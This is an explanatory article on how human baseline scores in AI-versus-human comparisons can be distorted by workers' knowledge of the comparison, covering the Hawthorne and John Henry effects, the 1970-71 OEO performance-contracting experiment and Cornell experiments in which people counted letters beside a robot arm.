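# How human baselines shift when workers know they are being compared with an AI

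## What a human baseline measures and how a comparison can disturb it

A human baseline is the measured human performance against which researchers judge an AI system. If a model answers 72% of the questions on a test correctly and a group of people answers 70%, the baseline is 70%, and the claim that the model outperforms people depends as much on that figure as on the model's own score. The people being tested often know that their results will be compared with an AI's. Knowing this, they may work harder than usual, hold back, give up, refuse to take part or copy the AI's answers. If they do, the baseline reflects both their skill at the task and their reaction to the comparison.

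There is little direct evidence on how large that reaction is or whether it raises or lowers performance. Evidence is direct when an experimenter varies what people know about the machine, ideally at random, and measures how their performance changes. Indirect evidence is much more common and comes from research on observation, rivalry or incentives in general, usually with no AI involved. The older studies of factory and office work, which supplied most of the vocabulary, are all indirect.

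### Where human baselines come from

The most familiar human baselines come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which developers score their models. Many benchmarks have no human score. The audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) found a human baseline for 49 of 101 visual benchmarks. *BetterBench* (2024) gives a benchmark full marks on this point only if its makers state human performance and explain how they obtained it, including whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, also requires reporting important differences between the test the AI took and the test the people took. What the people knew about the AI would reasonably count as one of those differences.

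In a human-versus-model study, researchers recruit people to do the same task as the system. A shadow trial (or silent trial) takes its baseline from real work instead. The AI runs on live cases, such as the scans arriving at a hospital, while its output stays hidden from the staff who handle them. Hiding the output stops the staff from copying it, but they may still know that a system is running and may work differently because they know.

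An uplift study is a randomised trial that compares people who have access to an AI with people who do not. The human baseline is the control group, whose members can often guess what they are missing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials, recommends giving the control group a placeholder interface with the same layout and the AI features switched off. It also recommends reporting openly when blinding is impossible because the AI's presence is obvious. A sham control goes further than a placeholder. It is a dummy version of the system, meant to keep people from telling whether the real one is running. That seems feasible for software that occasionally marks a spot on an image, but much less so for a chatbot, because people would recognise the dummy as soon as they asked it a question.

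### The baseline nobody can observe

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, define an effect as the difference between what happened to people who received a treatment and what would have happened to the same people, at the same time, without it. For human baselines, the treatment is workers' knowledge that they are being compared with an AI. The undisturbed baseline is how the same workers would have performed without knowing.

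No one can measure that quantity directly, because a radiologist cannot read a scan while both knowing and not knowing about the AI. Researchers can approximate it by testing similar people who don't know about the AI, or by testing the same people before they find out. Shadish and colleagues illustrate the weakness of each approach with a diet that protects infants with a metabolic disease. Infants on the diet may differ in other ways from infants off it, and infants compared before and after the diet will also have changed in other ways as time passed. Random assignment largely solves the problem of differences between groups in a big enough sample, so the best evidence on human baselines comes from experiments that randomly choose which people to tell about the AI.

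Such experiments also need to distinguish information effects from opponent effects. An information effect is the change in behaviour caused by what people hear about an AI, with everything else held fixed. An opponent effect is the change caused by how the AI acts, whatever people believe about it. If a chess player plays more cautiously after hearing that the opponent is a program, even though its moves are the ones a human would have made, that is an information effect. If the program plays a bizarre opening and the player gets confused, that is an opponent effect, which would have occurred even if the player had believed the opponent was human. People who answer benchmark questions alone never interact with the AI or see its output, so only the information effect can influence them.

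### How knowledge of a comparison acts

Most people first expect workers who know they are being compared to try harder. The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that someone is observing or studying you. The term usually refers to improvements, though the definition allows for changes in either direction and doesn't require a rival. Compensatory rivalry is narrower and refers to extra effort by people who know they are the comparison group for a new method or machine. Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell listed it in 1979 as a threat to validity, meaning a reason why a difference measured in a study may mislead. It is also called the John Henry effect, after the steel driver of legend who raced a steam drill. *Diffusion (or imitation) of treatments*, a Laerd Dissertation methods guide that draws on Cook and Campbell, gives an example close to the AI case. An organisation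 tries out a process that could reduce its need for manual labour, and the workers who still use the old process work especially hard during the experiment to lower the risk of losing their jobs.

Knowing about the comparison can also reduce effort. Cook and Campbell's list includes resentful demoralization, in which people who know they are the comparison group feel disadvantaged and try less hard. In an uplift study, these are people who signed up hoping to use the AI but were assigned to the control group. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base*, a textbook site, explains that rivalry tends to make the groups look alike, so a program that works may appear ineffective, while demoralization exaggerates the difference between them. In the AI examples in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, control participants who want to prove they can match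 the AI-assisted group shrink the estimated benefit of the AI, and discouraged participants inflate it.

Neither source gives a way to predict which of the two a given group will show. Workers are presumably more likely to show rivalry if they take pride in their craft and believe they can win, but this is a guess.

Gaming means responding to what the number will be used for. Its classic form is output restriction, which is deliberately working below capacity because measured output will set a future standard. The men in the bank wiring room at the Hawthorne plant did this in the early 1930s. Fear of losing a job can lead to output restriction as easily as to rivalry. A worker who thinks the trial will decide whether the machine is adopted has reason to speed up, but has reason to slow down if the machine is coming anyway and current output will become the quota. People can also game a comparison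 by choosing which tasks to bring to it or by not taking part, so that the baseline covers different people or tasks from those the researchers intended.

The last route is convergence, in which human answers become more like an AI's because people use the AI, see its output or learn from it. This can happen without any change in effort. An obvious example in an uplift study is a control participant who secretly uses a chatbot, which trial methodologists call contamination. A subtler example is an expert who has picked up a system's habits after working with it for a year.

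### The arithmetic of a disturbed baseline

Let B be the undisturbed baseline, M the model's score on the same scale, and d the amount by which knowledge of the comparison shifts the human score. The researchers want M − B. What they record for the people is B + d, so the lead they measure is

M − (B + d) = (M − B) − d.

Take B = 70 and M = 72. The model's true lead is 2 points. If people rise to the contest and d = +4, they score 74 and the model appears to lose by 2. If they lose heart and d = −4, they score 66 and the model appears to lead by 6. The model and the people's skill are identical in both cases, and one newspaper could report that humans still hold out while another reports a rout. In general, whenever the model is truly ahead, the winner changes as soon as d exceeds M − B, so close contests are the fragile ones. A model that leads by 30 points has little to fear from anyone's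 motivation. (Where a low number is the good one, as with hours per task, the signs reverse: extra effort makes d negative.)

A larger sample of people who know about the comparison narrows the margin of error around B + d but cannot separate B from d. The shift is also an average over individuals. If half the participants gain 4 points and the other half lose 4, d is zero and the mean happens to be correct, but the spread of scores is wrong, and so is any claim that compares the model with the top tenth of people.

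In the simplest form of convergence, exposure to the AI moves human scores a fraction w of the way towards the model's. Then d = w(M − B), and the measured lead is (1 − w)(M − B). If w is one half, the 2-point lead shrinks to 1 point. The gap shrinks whichever side is ahead, and the lead does not reverse unless human scores overshoot the model's. Real convergence can be messier, since people may pick up the model's errors along with its correct answers.

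In an uplift study both groups are human, and both can shift. Write A for the undisturbed performance of the group with the AI and C for that of the control group, with shifts a and c. The measured uplift is

(A + a) − (C + c) = (A − C) + (a − c),

so the bias is the shift in the AI group minus the shift in the control group. Let the true uplift be 5 points. With rivalry among the controls (a = 0, c = +4) the study reports 1 point. With demoralization (a = 0, c = −4) it reports 9. If everyone works harder because a researcher is watching, and by the same amount, the shifts cancel and the study reports the correct 5. The AI group can be the source of the trouble too: people who are excited about a new tool, or who sense that the study expects them to shine, push a above zero and inflate the result.

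A trial of flu vaccination shows what a shift in both groups might look like. In *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022) describe testing whether posters and pamphlets in doctors' waiting rooms raised vaccination. Uptake rose in both arms of the trial, while public health data indicated a fall, and they wondered whether the trial itself had caused the rise. If it had raised uptake equally in both arms, their estimate of the materials' effect would still be valid, but uptake in the control arm would be a poor guide to ordinary practice.

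This matters for AI because a benchmark comparison or a human-versus-model study has no second human group whose scores shift by the same amount, so d doesn't cancel out and all of it remains in the result. A control group that works well in an uplift study can therefore be a bad human baseline if someone later compares its score with that of a model working alone.

### What survives of the Hawthorne effect

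A standard value for d, or at least for the part that comes from observation, would be useful, and the Hawthorne studies are reputed to provide one. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers at Western Electric's Hawthorne Works, a telephone equipment factory in Cicero, near Chicago, varied the lighting in rooms where women assembled relays and wound coils of wire. According to the textbook account, output rose with every change, even when the light got worse, because the women were responding to the attention.

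Nobody had formally analysed the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, and most scholars believed they had been destroyed, until Levitt and List (2009) found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston for *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*. The engineers had made all their lighting changes on Mondays. Output was higher on those Mondays than on the days before, but it also rose on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because Saturday output was always very low. In the first year, output climbed to about 10% above its starting level and fell back when the experiments paused for the summer. This resembles a Hawthorne effect, but the next year output rose in all three rooms and fell again in summer, even though only one room was still in the experiment.

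The remaining effects were modest. While experiments were under way, output was 3 to 4% higher than before they began, after adjustment for trends, weather and the amount of light. That difference disappeared when Levitt and List added controls specific to each room and month, and they leave open whether it was a slow effect of the experiments or had an unrelated cause. Output also responded more to artificial light, which the women knew the engineers controlled, than to daylight, but a one-standard-deviation change in artificial light changed output by less than 1%. The later relay-assembly experiments, which changed rest breaks and working hours, also contributed to the legend. Their daily records for the first thirteen periods gave little support for a Hawthorne effect, though a naive reading could suggest one. In the published version of the study, Levitt and List (2011) call the famous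 data patterns "entirely fictional" and report only subtler signs of a possible effect.

Even a subtle effect would matter in a close comparison. A rise of 3 to 4% on a baseline of 70 is between 2 and 3 points, which would eliminate the model's lead in the example above.

Modern evidence comes mostly from health research. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to test whether taking part in research changes behaviour. Twelve of them found at least some statistically significant effect. Pooling the studies with yes-or-no outcomes gave an odds ratio of 1.17, where 1 means no effect. At that ratio, if half of people would do something unobserved, about 54% would do it as research participants. The five randomised trials in the pool, which deserve the most trust, gave 1.06, or between 51 and 52%, with a confidence interval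 from 0.98 to 1.14 that includes no effect. The studies differed so much in what they did to people that McCambridge and colleagues doubt there is a single Hawthorne effect, and they think any effect depends heavily on the task and the setting.

There is therefore no standard figure for the Hawthorne effect that a researcher could subtract from a human baseline, and naming the effect is not enough reason to dismiss a baseline. None of these studies compared workers with a machine, so they are evidence about the effects of being observed, not of competing with an AI.

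### What people can do and what they will do

Observation has a larger and better-understood effect when workers are also expected to give full effort. Work psychologists distinguish typical performance, which is how people perform in ordinary work, from maximum performance, which is how they perform when they know they are being tested and try their hardest. Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli brought the distinction into the study of jobs in 1988 with research on supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance by the speed that the tills recorded during normal shifts. They measured maximum performance by having the cashiers ring up standard loads of groceries, knowing it was a test and that they should do their best. The two measures were only weakly related, so the fastest cashiers on the test were often not the fastest at work.

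In their model, maximum performance has three conditions: people know that someone is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to give their all, and the test is short enough for them to keep it up. Under those conditions nearly everyone is motivated, so differences in score mostly reflect ability. In everyday work, motivation also varies, so scores reflect both ability and motivation.

Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested the model on 138 people, recruited at a university psychology department, who looked up computer hardware prices on two retailers' websites. The task was deliberately dull, and eight further volunteers walked out. Participants worked alone for an hour and a half on a computer with games and open internet access. After about 45 minutes the experimenter returned, watched for five minutes and left. Participants found 0.65 correct prices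 a minute before the visit, 0.87 during it and 0.70 afterwards. Output under observation was therefore about a third higher than before and a quarter higher than afterwards. Practice cannot explain the gain, because output fell once the experimenter had left. The extra output came from effort. Participants spent 82% of the observed minutes on the task, against 70% before and 59% after, and their search strategies did not improve.

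The visit also changed how the students ranked against one another. Performance under observation correlated .65 with performance before it and .49 with performance after it, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Part of the shortfall from 1 is noise, since the two unobserved periods correlated only .73 with each other. Scores on a knowledge test correlated .50 with observed performance but only .33 and .25 with performance in the unobserved periods. This evidence is indirect, because it comes from students and a human watcher, but it describes fairly well what happens when researchers recruit people for an hour, give them a test and treat the result as human performance.

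A program that finds 0.80 correct prices a minute would beat these participants when they work alone and lose to them when someone is watching. Both results are correct, and which one to use depends on the question. A retailer deciding whether to hand the price checks to software needs the typical figure, because the software would replace typical work. Testing a claim that the program exceeds human ability requires the maximum figure, because comparing the program with bored people who have games on their desktops would be unfair.

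Whether extra effort under test is an error therefore depends on the claim the baseline is meant to support. A baseline can record people's best effort and still be undisturbed by the comparison with an AI, because researchers can tell people they are being tested without telling them that the opponent is an AI. They can pay well, set a time limit, ask for people's best work and leave the AI unmentioned. This gives a baseline of maximum performance free of rivalry and resentment. If researchers also mention the AI, scores may rise or fall again, and an experimenter who introduces the test and the AI together cannot tell how much of the change is due to the AI.

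## Teachers compared with teaching contractors, 1970–71

In a 1972 education magazine article, Gary Saretsky introduced the term "John Henry effect" to explain the result of an American school experiment that compared ordinary teachers with private companies. In the 1970–71 school year, the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO), a federal anti-poverty agency, paid six firms to teach reading and mathematics to children from low-income families and measured the children's progress against that of pupils in ordinary classrooms. The experiment provides only indirect evidence about AI, because the rivals were companies (though some used teaching machines) and OEO did not vary what the ordinary teachers knew. But its human baseline came from a full year of real work by people who had some reason to fear the result, conditions that an hour of paid testing cannot reproduce.

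### The contest and its official result

Under a performance contract, a school district pays an outside company according to how much its pupils' measured achievement improves. Nearly 100 school districts had tried performance contracts by the time of Hall and Stucker's *Performance Contracting in Education* (1971). Encouraging first reports from a project in Texarkana, Arkansas, prompted OEO to organise a much larger trial, but the Texarkana company was later found to have been teaching to the tests.

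The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, described the trial in its 1973 report, *Evaluation Of The Office Of Economic Opportunity's Performance Contracting Experiment*. OEO spent about $6 million and assigned each firm three school districts, 18 in all. About 27,000 pupils in grades 1 to 3 and 7 to 9 took part. The firms taught the experimental groups, while the control pupils had their usual lessons at other schools in the same districts.

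Up to three quarters of a firm's fee depended on how much pupils gained between standardised tests at the start and end of the year. The rest depended on five shorter tests in between. Each firm guaranteed a minimum gain and earned nothing on the main tests for a pupil who fell short. One firm promised 1.5 grade levels in the secondary grades, where a grade level is roughly a year's progress for an average pupil. It earned $82.50 per subject for each pupil who reached that mark, plus $15 for every further tenth of a grade. The firm would earn $285 for a pupil who gained 2.0 in reading and 1.8 in mathematics, but nothing for one who gained 1.0 and 0.8. These were bold terms, since the pupils were already well behind. Based on the pupils' actual test gains, the firms earned an average of 33% of what they could have earned.

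The firms' pupils and the control pupils made almost the same progress. These are the average gains in grade levels (the first-grade tests did not convert to that scale):

| Grade | Reading, firms | Reading, control | Mathematics, firms | Mathematics, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
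| 9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

OEO concluded that the firms "did not perform significantly better" than ordinary schools. Some differences in raw scores were statistically significant, but OEO counted a difference as educationally important only if it exceeded half a grade, and none did. Science News reported the finding in February 1972 under the headline *OEO Gives Contract Teaching a Big F*.

GAO thought the question was still open. OEO had given the firms the weakest schools in each district, so the control pupils started ahead in 119 of 212 comparisons and the firms' pupils in only 18. Pupils who start ahead tend to progress faster, which biased the result against the firms. The firms also started late, and four of them told OEO that it took about four months to reach the position a school is normally in by September. *A Statistical Analysis of the OEO Experiment in Educational Performance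 Contracting* (Garfinkel and Gramlich, 1973) allowed for the poor matching and for errors in the first test, and still found that the firms had brought no great improvement.

### Saretsky's argument

In his 1972 *Phi Delta Kappan* article, Saretsky proposed a different reason for the tie. He thought the control teachers had behaved like John Henry, who in the American ballads beat the steam drill and died of the effort. The historian Scott Reynolds Nelson has found a prisoner of that name in Virginia records, a convict hired out to a railway that used steam drills at one of its tunnels. The evidence for the race consists of songs and of memories collected decades later, and Nelson thinks the man died of silicosis, a lung disease caused by rock dust.

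The control teachers knew about the contest and had reason to see it as a threat, since a win for the firms might lead districts to hand more teaching to contractors. Saretsky argued that they therefore worked harder than usual, and that their pupils gained more than pupils had in earlier years. If he was right, OEO compared the firms with teachers making an exceptional effort, and the tie is weak evidence of how the firms would have done against ordinary teaching.

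There is good evidence that teachers in general knew about the contracts and disliked them. Time magazine reported a poll in which two-thirds of school-board members were interested in trying performance contracting. In a January 1971 column, now on the Albert Shanker Institute's website, the union leader Albert Shanker complained halfway through the experiment that such experiments were "doomed to succeed". Teacher strikes hampered the projects in four districts, and unions and school officials put considerable pressure on four others. It is less clear that the control teachers worked harder in response. They worked in different schools from the contractors, and people who oppose a project may instead obstruct or ignore it.

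Saretsky (1975) later argued more generally, in *The John Henry Effect*, that members of a control group may perform atypically if they think an innovation threatens their job, salary, status or usual way of working. He described four evaluations in which he believed this had happened. "Atypically" is broader than "better" and would also cover a threatened teacher who gave up.

### What earlier years can reveal

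The comparison with earlier years is the most useful part of the argument because it gives a way to estimate the shift. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm's pupils and the control pupils both gain 0.8 of a grade in a year, so the firm appears to have no advantage. If the same control teachers' pupils had gained 0.6 per year before anyone announced the contest, then 0.6 is an estimate of the undisturbed baseline and the other 0.2 is an estimate of the shift. The firm is therefore 0.2 ahead of ordinary teaching.

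A single earlier year is a weak basis for comparison because that year may also have been unusual. In *A Guide to Educational Performance Contracting*, Haggart, Sumner and Harsh (1972) preferred a series of measurements over time to one test before a programme and one after it. With several earlier years, a researcher can see whether results in the contest year fall outside the usual variation or continue a trend.

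OEO's main comparison used only the two tests from 1970–71, but the starting scores give a rough estimate of how much control pupils would normally gain in a year. In reading, control pupils entering grade 8 were 0.6 of a grade ahead of those entering grade 7. If the two groups were otherwise alike, control pupils in grade 7 would be expected to gain about that much over the year, but they gained 0.3. Across grades 2, 7 and 8 in both subjects, the expected gain by this method averages 0.75 and the actual gain 0.65. Only the grade 8 gains look unusually large, at 1.0 in each subject against an expected 0.8 in reading and 0.7 in mathematics.

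This check is crude because it compares different children, and because the starting scores are a full year apart while the gains cover only the school year. A modest shift could easily go undetected. Still, a strong and general John Henry effect should have pushed the control gains above the expected figures in most grades, and in grades 2 and 7 the gains were below them.

The size of the gains also limits how much rivalry can explain. To meet OEO's standard, the firms needed a lead of more than half a grade. In grade 3 reading they led by 0.1, so to hide a lead that large, rivalry would have had to add more than 0.4 to the control pupils' gain. Those pupils gained only 0.2, so their scores would have had to fall without the contest. The same is true of grade 2 in both subjects, grade 3 mathematics and grade 7 reading. In the other five cases, rivalry would have to account for more than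 half of the control pupils' gain. It therefore seems very unlikely that the John Henry effect alone concealed a success of the size OEO was looking for, although it could have concealed a smaller one, or a large one in a particular district.

### Other reasons for a large control gain

Where control pupils did beat earlier years, the reason could be their teachers' effort, but it could also be regression to the mean. Unusually low scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, partly because some children score badly on a bad day and do better next time without having learned anything. OEO wanted the most academically deficient pupils in each school, including the control schools. If a school chose them by low scores that were partly bad luck, their later scores could rise faster than those of whole classes in earlier years. A fair comparison would select the earlier pupils by the same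 rule. Regression should have helped the firms' pupils too, so it could make it look as if there was a John Henry effect, but it does not explain why the firms failed to win.

Changes in testing are another problem. Grade levels depend on the sample of children a test publisher used to set its scale, so a gain on OEO's test may not be equivalent to the same gain on a test the district used before. Testing conditions also changed. OEO hired its testing contractor less than two weeks before term began in several districts, and at seven of them some groups took the first test in classes above the size limit. If crowding and confusion lowered the autumn scores, an orderly spring test would show a large gain regardless of how the teachers behaved.

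With 18 districts, six grades and two subjects, some control groups will do remarkably well by chance, so anyone who looks for rivalry after seeing the results will find examples. OEO reported extraordinarily large control gains at some sites, but it also reported extraordinarily small ones, and rivalry explains only the large ones. A better test would be whether control pupils gained more in the eight districts with strikes or strong opposition than in the other ten, though strikes can also make pupils miss lessons.

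Even if scores really rose, it would still be unclear what the teachers had done to raise them. OEO monitored the firms to stop them from teaching to the tests but took no such precaution in the control schools. In nine of the ten districts with records, control classes in grades 1 to 3 also spent more time on reading than the firms' classes did, and in three they spent more than twice as long. The longer lessons may have been a response to the contest or simply the usual timetable. GAO concluded that nobody could be sure the control results were typical of those schools. This supports Saretsky's suspicion of the baseline but not his explanation.

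### Evidence from other school experiments

In *A reverse Hawthorne effect in educational evaluation*, Irvine and Zdep (1970) examined a study of broadcast media in schools in which the control class scored higher on the final test than the classes with the broadcasts. They had enough data from a larger project to test several explanations, and concluded that the control teacher had worked harder to express her dissatisfaction that the project had not chosen her. The case is closer to AI because she was competing at least partly with a technology, but it involves only one class, and Irvine and Zdep looked for an explanation after seeing the surprising result. It also doesn't fit the standard terms well, because feeling passed over is the usual cause of resentful demoralization, yet this teacher apparently did more work instead of less.

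Larger reviews provide little evidence that school experiments routinely change how their control groups perform. Adair, Sharpe and Huynh (1989), in *Hawthorne Control Procedures in Educational Experiments*, collected 86 studies with a special control group meant to capture the Hawthorne effect. Researchers gave pupils in these groups extra attention or a substitute activity, or told them that they were in an experiment. In the 38 studies that also had an untreated group and usable data, the special control groups outscored the untreated ones by an average of 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.08. The educational treatments produced an average gain of 0.20 standard deviations.

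The review's estimate is much less precise for the eight studies closest to Saretsky's case, which dealt with awareness of being in an experiment. Their average effect was 0.05, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.19. The top of that range is almost as large as the average benefit of the treatments, so the awareness effect could still be big enough to cancel out a typical improvement in teaching.

The children who did substitute activities in these studies also had nothing to lose if the new method worked, unlike teachers whose jobs might go to a contractor. Adair and colleagues suspected that people's beliefs about an experiment's purpose and likely outcome matter more than merely knowing they are in one. Their review is therefore good evidence against a general Hawthorne effect in schools, but only weak evidence against rivalry among people who think they could lose their jobs because of an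 experiment.

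## Counting letters beside a robot: effort against a visible machine competitor

Two laboratory experiments at Cornell University provide direct evidence on how people's effort changes with the strength of a machine they know about. In both, people worked alongside a robot arm whose speed changed at random from round to round. The control teachers of 1970–71 faced one kind of rival for one year, so their results cannot show how people respond as a rival gets stronger. *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots* (Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues, 2019) had people compete with the robot for money, while *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments* (Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues, 2023) let people profit from the robot's work. Because the robot was there in every round, neither experiment shows how people would have worked without it.

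### Ten rounds with a robot arm

Each experiment had 60 participants, nearly all of them students. They sat facing the robot arm and a screen that displayed strings of 20 letters. They counted the Gs in each string (always three, four or five), put a block in the bin with the matching number and clicked a button so that a camera could check the answer. A correct answer earned a point and a new string, while a wrong one blocked further answers for ten seconds. The robot did the same job with its own strings and never miscounted. After a practice round, participants worked for ten paid rounds of two minutes and could stop any round early.

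Before each round, participants saw the robot's projected score, which ranged from 5 to 45, and the prize, which ranged from 10 cents to just under $4. Their points affected their chance of winning the prize but not its size. A robotic voice read out that chance every five seconds as they worked. The next day, they came back to roll a virtual 100-sided die for each prize.

Let h be the human's score and r the robot's. In the competition, the chance of winning was

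p = (h − r + 50)/100.

When the robot's work helped the human, it was

p = (h + r)/100.

Each extra point the human scores adds one percentage point to p under either rule, whatever the robot scores. If the prize is $2, that point is worth 2 cents on average. Someone who cared only about expected earnings and the effort of counting would therefore ignore the robot.

### Why a faster robot could still matter

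The researchers expected people to respond to the robot because of disappointment aversion. On this theory, people judge an outcome against what they expected, and falling short hurts more than exceeding expectations by the same amount pleases. Losing therefore disappoints someone who had a 90% chance of winning far more than someone who had a 10% chance.

Write v for the prize, C(h) for the cost of effort and λ for the weight of a disappointment relative to a pleasant surprise, with λ greater than 1. Winning has probability p and brings a pleasant surprise of (1 − p)v. Losing has probability 1 − p and brings a disappointment of pv, weighted by λ. The value of a round is then

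U = −C(h) + pv + p(1 − p)v − λ(1 − p)pv.

The last two terms combine into −(λ − 1)p(1 − p)v, which is the net cost of possible disappointment. That cost is greatest at even odds and disappears when the result is certain. Below even odds, an extra point raises a person's hopes and so increases the cost. Above even odds, it brings the person closer to a sure win and reduces the cost. Leaving aside effort, the next point is worth

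(v/100)[1 + (λ − 1)(2p − 1)],

which rises with p. A faster robot lowers p in the competition and raises it when earnings are shared, so the theory predicts less effort in the first case and more in the second. The table shows the values for a person with 20 points, a $2 prize and λ = 2, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Robot's score | Chance of winning, competing | Value of next point | Chance of winning, sharing | Value of next point |
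|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 2.4 cents | 30% | 1.2 cents |
| 30 | 40% | 1.6 cents | 50% | 2.0 cents |

### About five seconds of work

In the competition, each additional robot point lowered the human score by an average of 0.043 points (standard error 0.014). When earnings were shared, each additional robot point raised the human score by 0.023 points, but with a standard error of 0.018, the true effect could easily be zero. The difference between the two effects, 0.066 points (standard error 0.023), is more clearly distinct from zero than the shared-earnings effect.

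A robot 20 points faster would lower a competing person's score by 0.86 of a point, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 1.4. With shared earnings, it would raise the score by 0.46, with an interval from about −0.2 to 1.2. The average human score in the competition was 20.4, so the loss is about 4%, or roughly five seconds' work in a two-minute round. Going from the slowest robot to the fastest lowered scores by only 1.7 points. Average scores rose by 2.3 points between the first paid round and the last, so practice made more difference than a robot 20 points faster. Klehe and Anderson found a much larger effect when an experimenter came in to watch, which raised output by about a third.

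A 4% fall could still matter in a close comparison, but the figure probably does not carry over to benchmarks, because people who answer benchmark questions are rarely paid less when the model does well.

Money had little effect on these participants either. Raising the prize from 10 cents to $3.80 went with a gain of only 1.15 points, and Kshirsagar and colleagues could not rule out that it had no effect. Dreyfuss and colleagues suggest that the robot's effect might be larger in jobs where effort responds more to pay. That is plausible, but it would mean that the 4% depends partly on the participants being students and the task being counting letters.

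The average also hides the people who gave up. Participants ended 63 of the 600 competition rounds early, and they were more likely to do so when the robot was fast. Dreyfuss and colleagues estimate in their appendix that a robot 20 points faster shortened the average round by 3.8 seconds and reduced the share of completed rounds by 5 percentage points. At the average pace, participants would score about two thirds of a point in 3.8 seconds, which accounts for most of the 0.86-point effect. The calculation is rough, because those who quit may have been slower than average, but it suggests that discouragement came more from abandoned rounds than from everyone working a little more slowly. If so, researchers could detect much of it by recording who stops early and when. Dropping the unfinished rounds would bias the baseline toward the people who were hardest to discourage.

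Two coders read participants' comments from the competition. Depending on the coder, 17 or 20 of the 60 participants said they worked harder when the robot was slower. Another 6 or 10 said the opposite, including one who "tried much harder when the robot was better", and 8 or 12 said they always did their best. A small average effect can therefore include both discouragement and rivalry. In the shared-earnings experiment, 11 participants still saw the robot as a competitor, even though a fast robot earned them money.

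### Bad odds or a machine opponent

Instead of disappointment aversion, the fall in effort may reflect participants treating the robot's projected score as a target and giving up when it looked out of reach. Dreyfuss and colleagues argue against this explanation because the discouragement vanished in the shared-earnings experiment, even though a fast robot set an equally high target.

That argument would be stronger if the two experiments had differed only in their pay rule. The competition took place in summer 2018 and the shared-earnings experiment in spring 2019, with different participants, and the instructions told people to "compete" in the first and to "collaborate" in the second. The word alone could affect whether people see a robot's score as a target. The robot's speed was random within each experiment, which is good reason to trust each estimate of the effect of speed, but the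 difference between the estimates could come from the pay rule, the wording or both. This matters for human baselines because a researcher who invites people to "beat the AI" changes the wording without changing what the AI does.

Disappointment aversion also predicts that a fast robot should discourage people most in the high-prize rounds, because disappointment should hurt more when the prize is large. Kshirsagar and colleagues found no sign of this. They note that the theory can fit their results if people care about winning a round regardless of how much it pays, but they doubt that such a model would be useful in many other settings.

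It is also unclear whether it mattered that the rival was a machine. The Cornell team adapted their design from a 2012 experiment by David Gill and Victoria Prowse in which people competed with other people. When Dreyfuss and colleagues reanalysed those data, each extra point by the person who went first lowered the other person's score by 0.045, with a standard error of 0.026. The tasks were different, so the close match with 0.043 may be partly luck. Still, the simplest reading is that poor odds discourage people a little, whether the rival is a person or a machine.

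### Feeling less able

The robot had a larger effect on people's confidence than on their work. After each round, participants rated from 1 to 7 how true it was that they felt confident in their ability to do the task well. In the competition, each additional point the robot scored lowered that rating by 0.023, so a robot that scored 20 more points would lower it by almost half a point. With shared earnings, the same 20 points would lower it by 0.16.

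People felt less competent beside a fast robot even when they had counted just as many strings. The task was the same in every round, and when Kshirsagar and colleagues controlled for each person's own score, the effect barely moved, from −0.023 to −0.021. A one-standard-deviation rise in the robot's score lowered people's confidence in the competition by 0.27 standard deviations and their output by 0.11. Asking participants whether an AI put them off is therefore a poor way to estimate how much it changed their performance.

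Being outperformed by a machine can also change how people see it. HIIG's *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), an article from a Berlin internet research institute, reports a vignette study in which 797 people imagined that they had just finished a poker tournament. They read that a human or an AI opponent had matched or outperformed them, then said how willing they would be to work with that opponent on an unrelated task. People were generally more willing to work with the AI than with a human, but if the AI had outperformed them, they trusted it much less and rated it as less competent. The Cornell participants instead rated faster robots as more competent, perhaps because they could watch the robot's score climb. The vignette study did not measure effort, so it is relevant to baselines mainly because of recruitment, as people who have already lost to an AI might be less willing to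 sign up for another comparison.

### No round without the robot

The largest gap in the Cornell experiments is that they had no round without the robot, so the results cannot show what the students would have scored alone. The researchers varied the robot's speed, but it was running even in the competition's practice round, at a speed worth about 24 points.

The competition results imply that students scored about 21.3 on average beside the slowest robot and 19.5 beside the fastest. If the same students would have scored 18 alone, every robot made them work harder, though the fast ones did so less. If they would have scored 23 alone, every robot held them back. The data fit both possibilities equally well, so they don't show whether the robots raised or lowered the human baseline. "Discouragement" here means only that students did worse beside a fast robot than beside a slow one.

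Comparing the two experiments does not show whether competition lowers scores. Participants averaged 22.2 points when earnings were shared and 20.4 when they competed, but the shared-earnings experiment also had an easier counting task because it left out C, O and Q, the letters most easily mistaken for G.

A group that counted letters alone would have filled the gap if paid on the same terms. The researchers could have given its members a fixed number in place of r and called it a bonus or a handicap. The odds would then have been identical, and any remaining difference in scores would have come from the robot's presence and knowing about it.

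### Working beside software instead of people

Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo (2019), in *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, varied whether a machine was present, but only by replacing a person with it. Participants worked in lines of three, and each had 12 seconds to add a coloured pattern to a grid before it moved to the next worker. In half the conditions, a program replaced one of the three workers. The researchers matched its speed and error rate to the human average, and participants knew which position it held. People produced less in lines with the program (p = 0.012), although their own pay followed the same rules. The published version, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo (2023), *Peer effects in an automated world*, reports that the shortfall was larger when the team shared its earnings.

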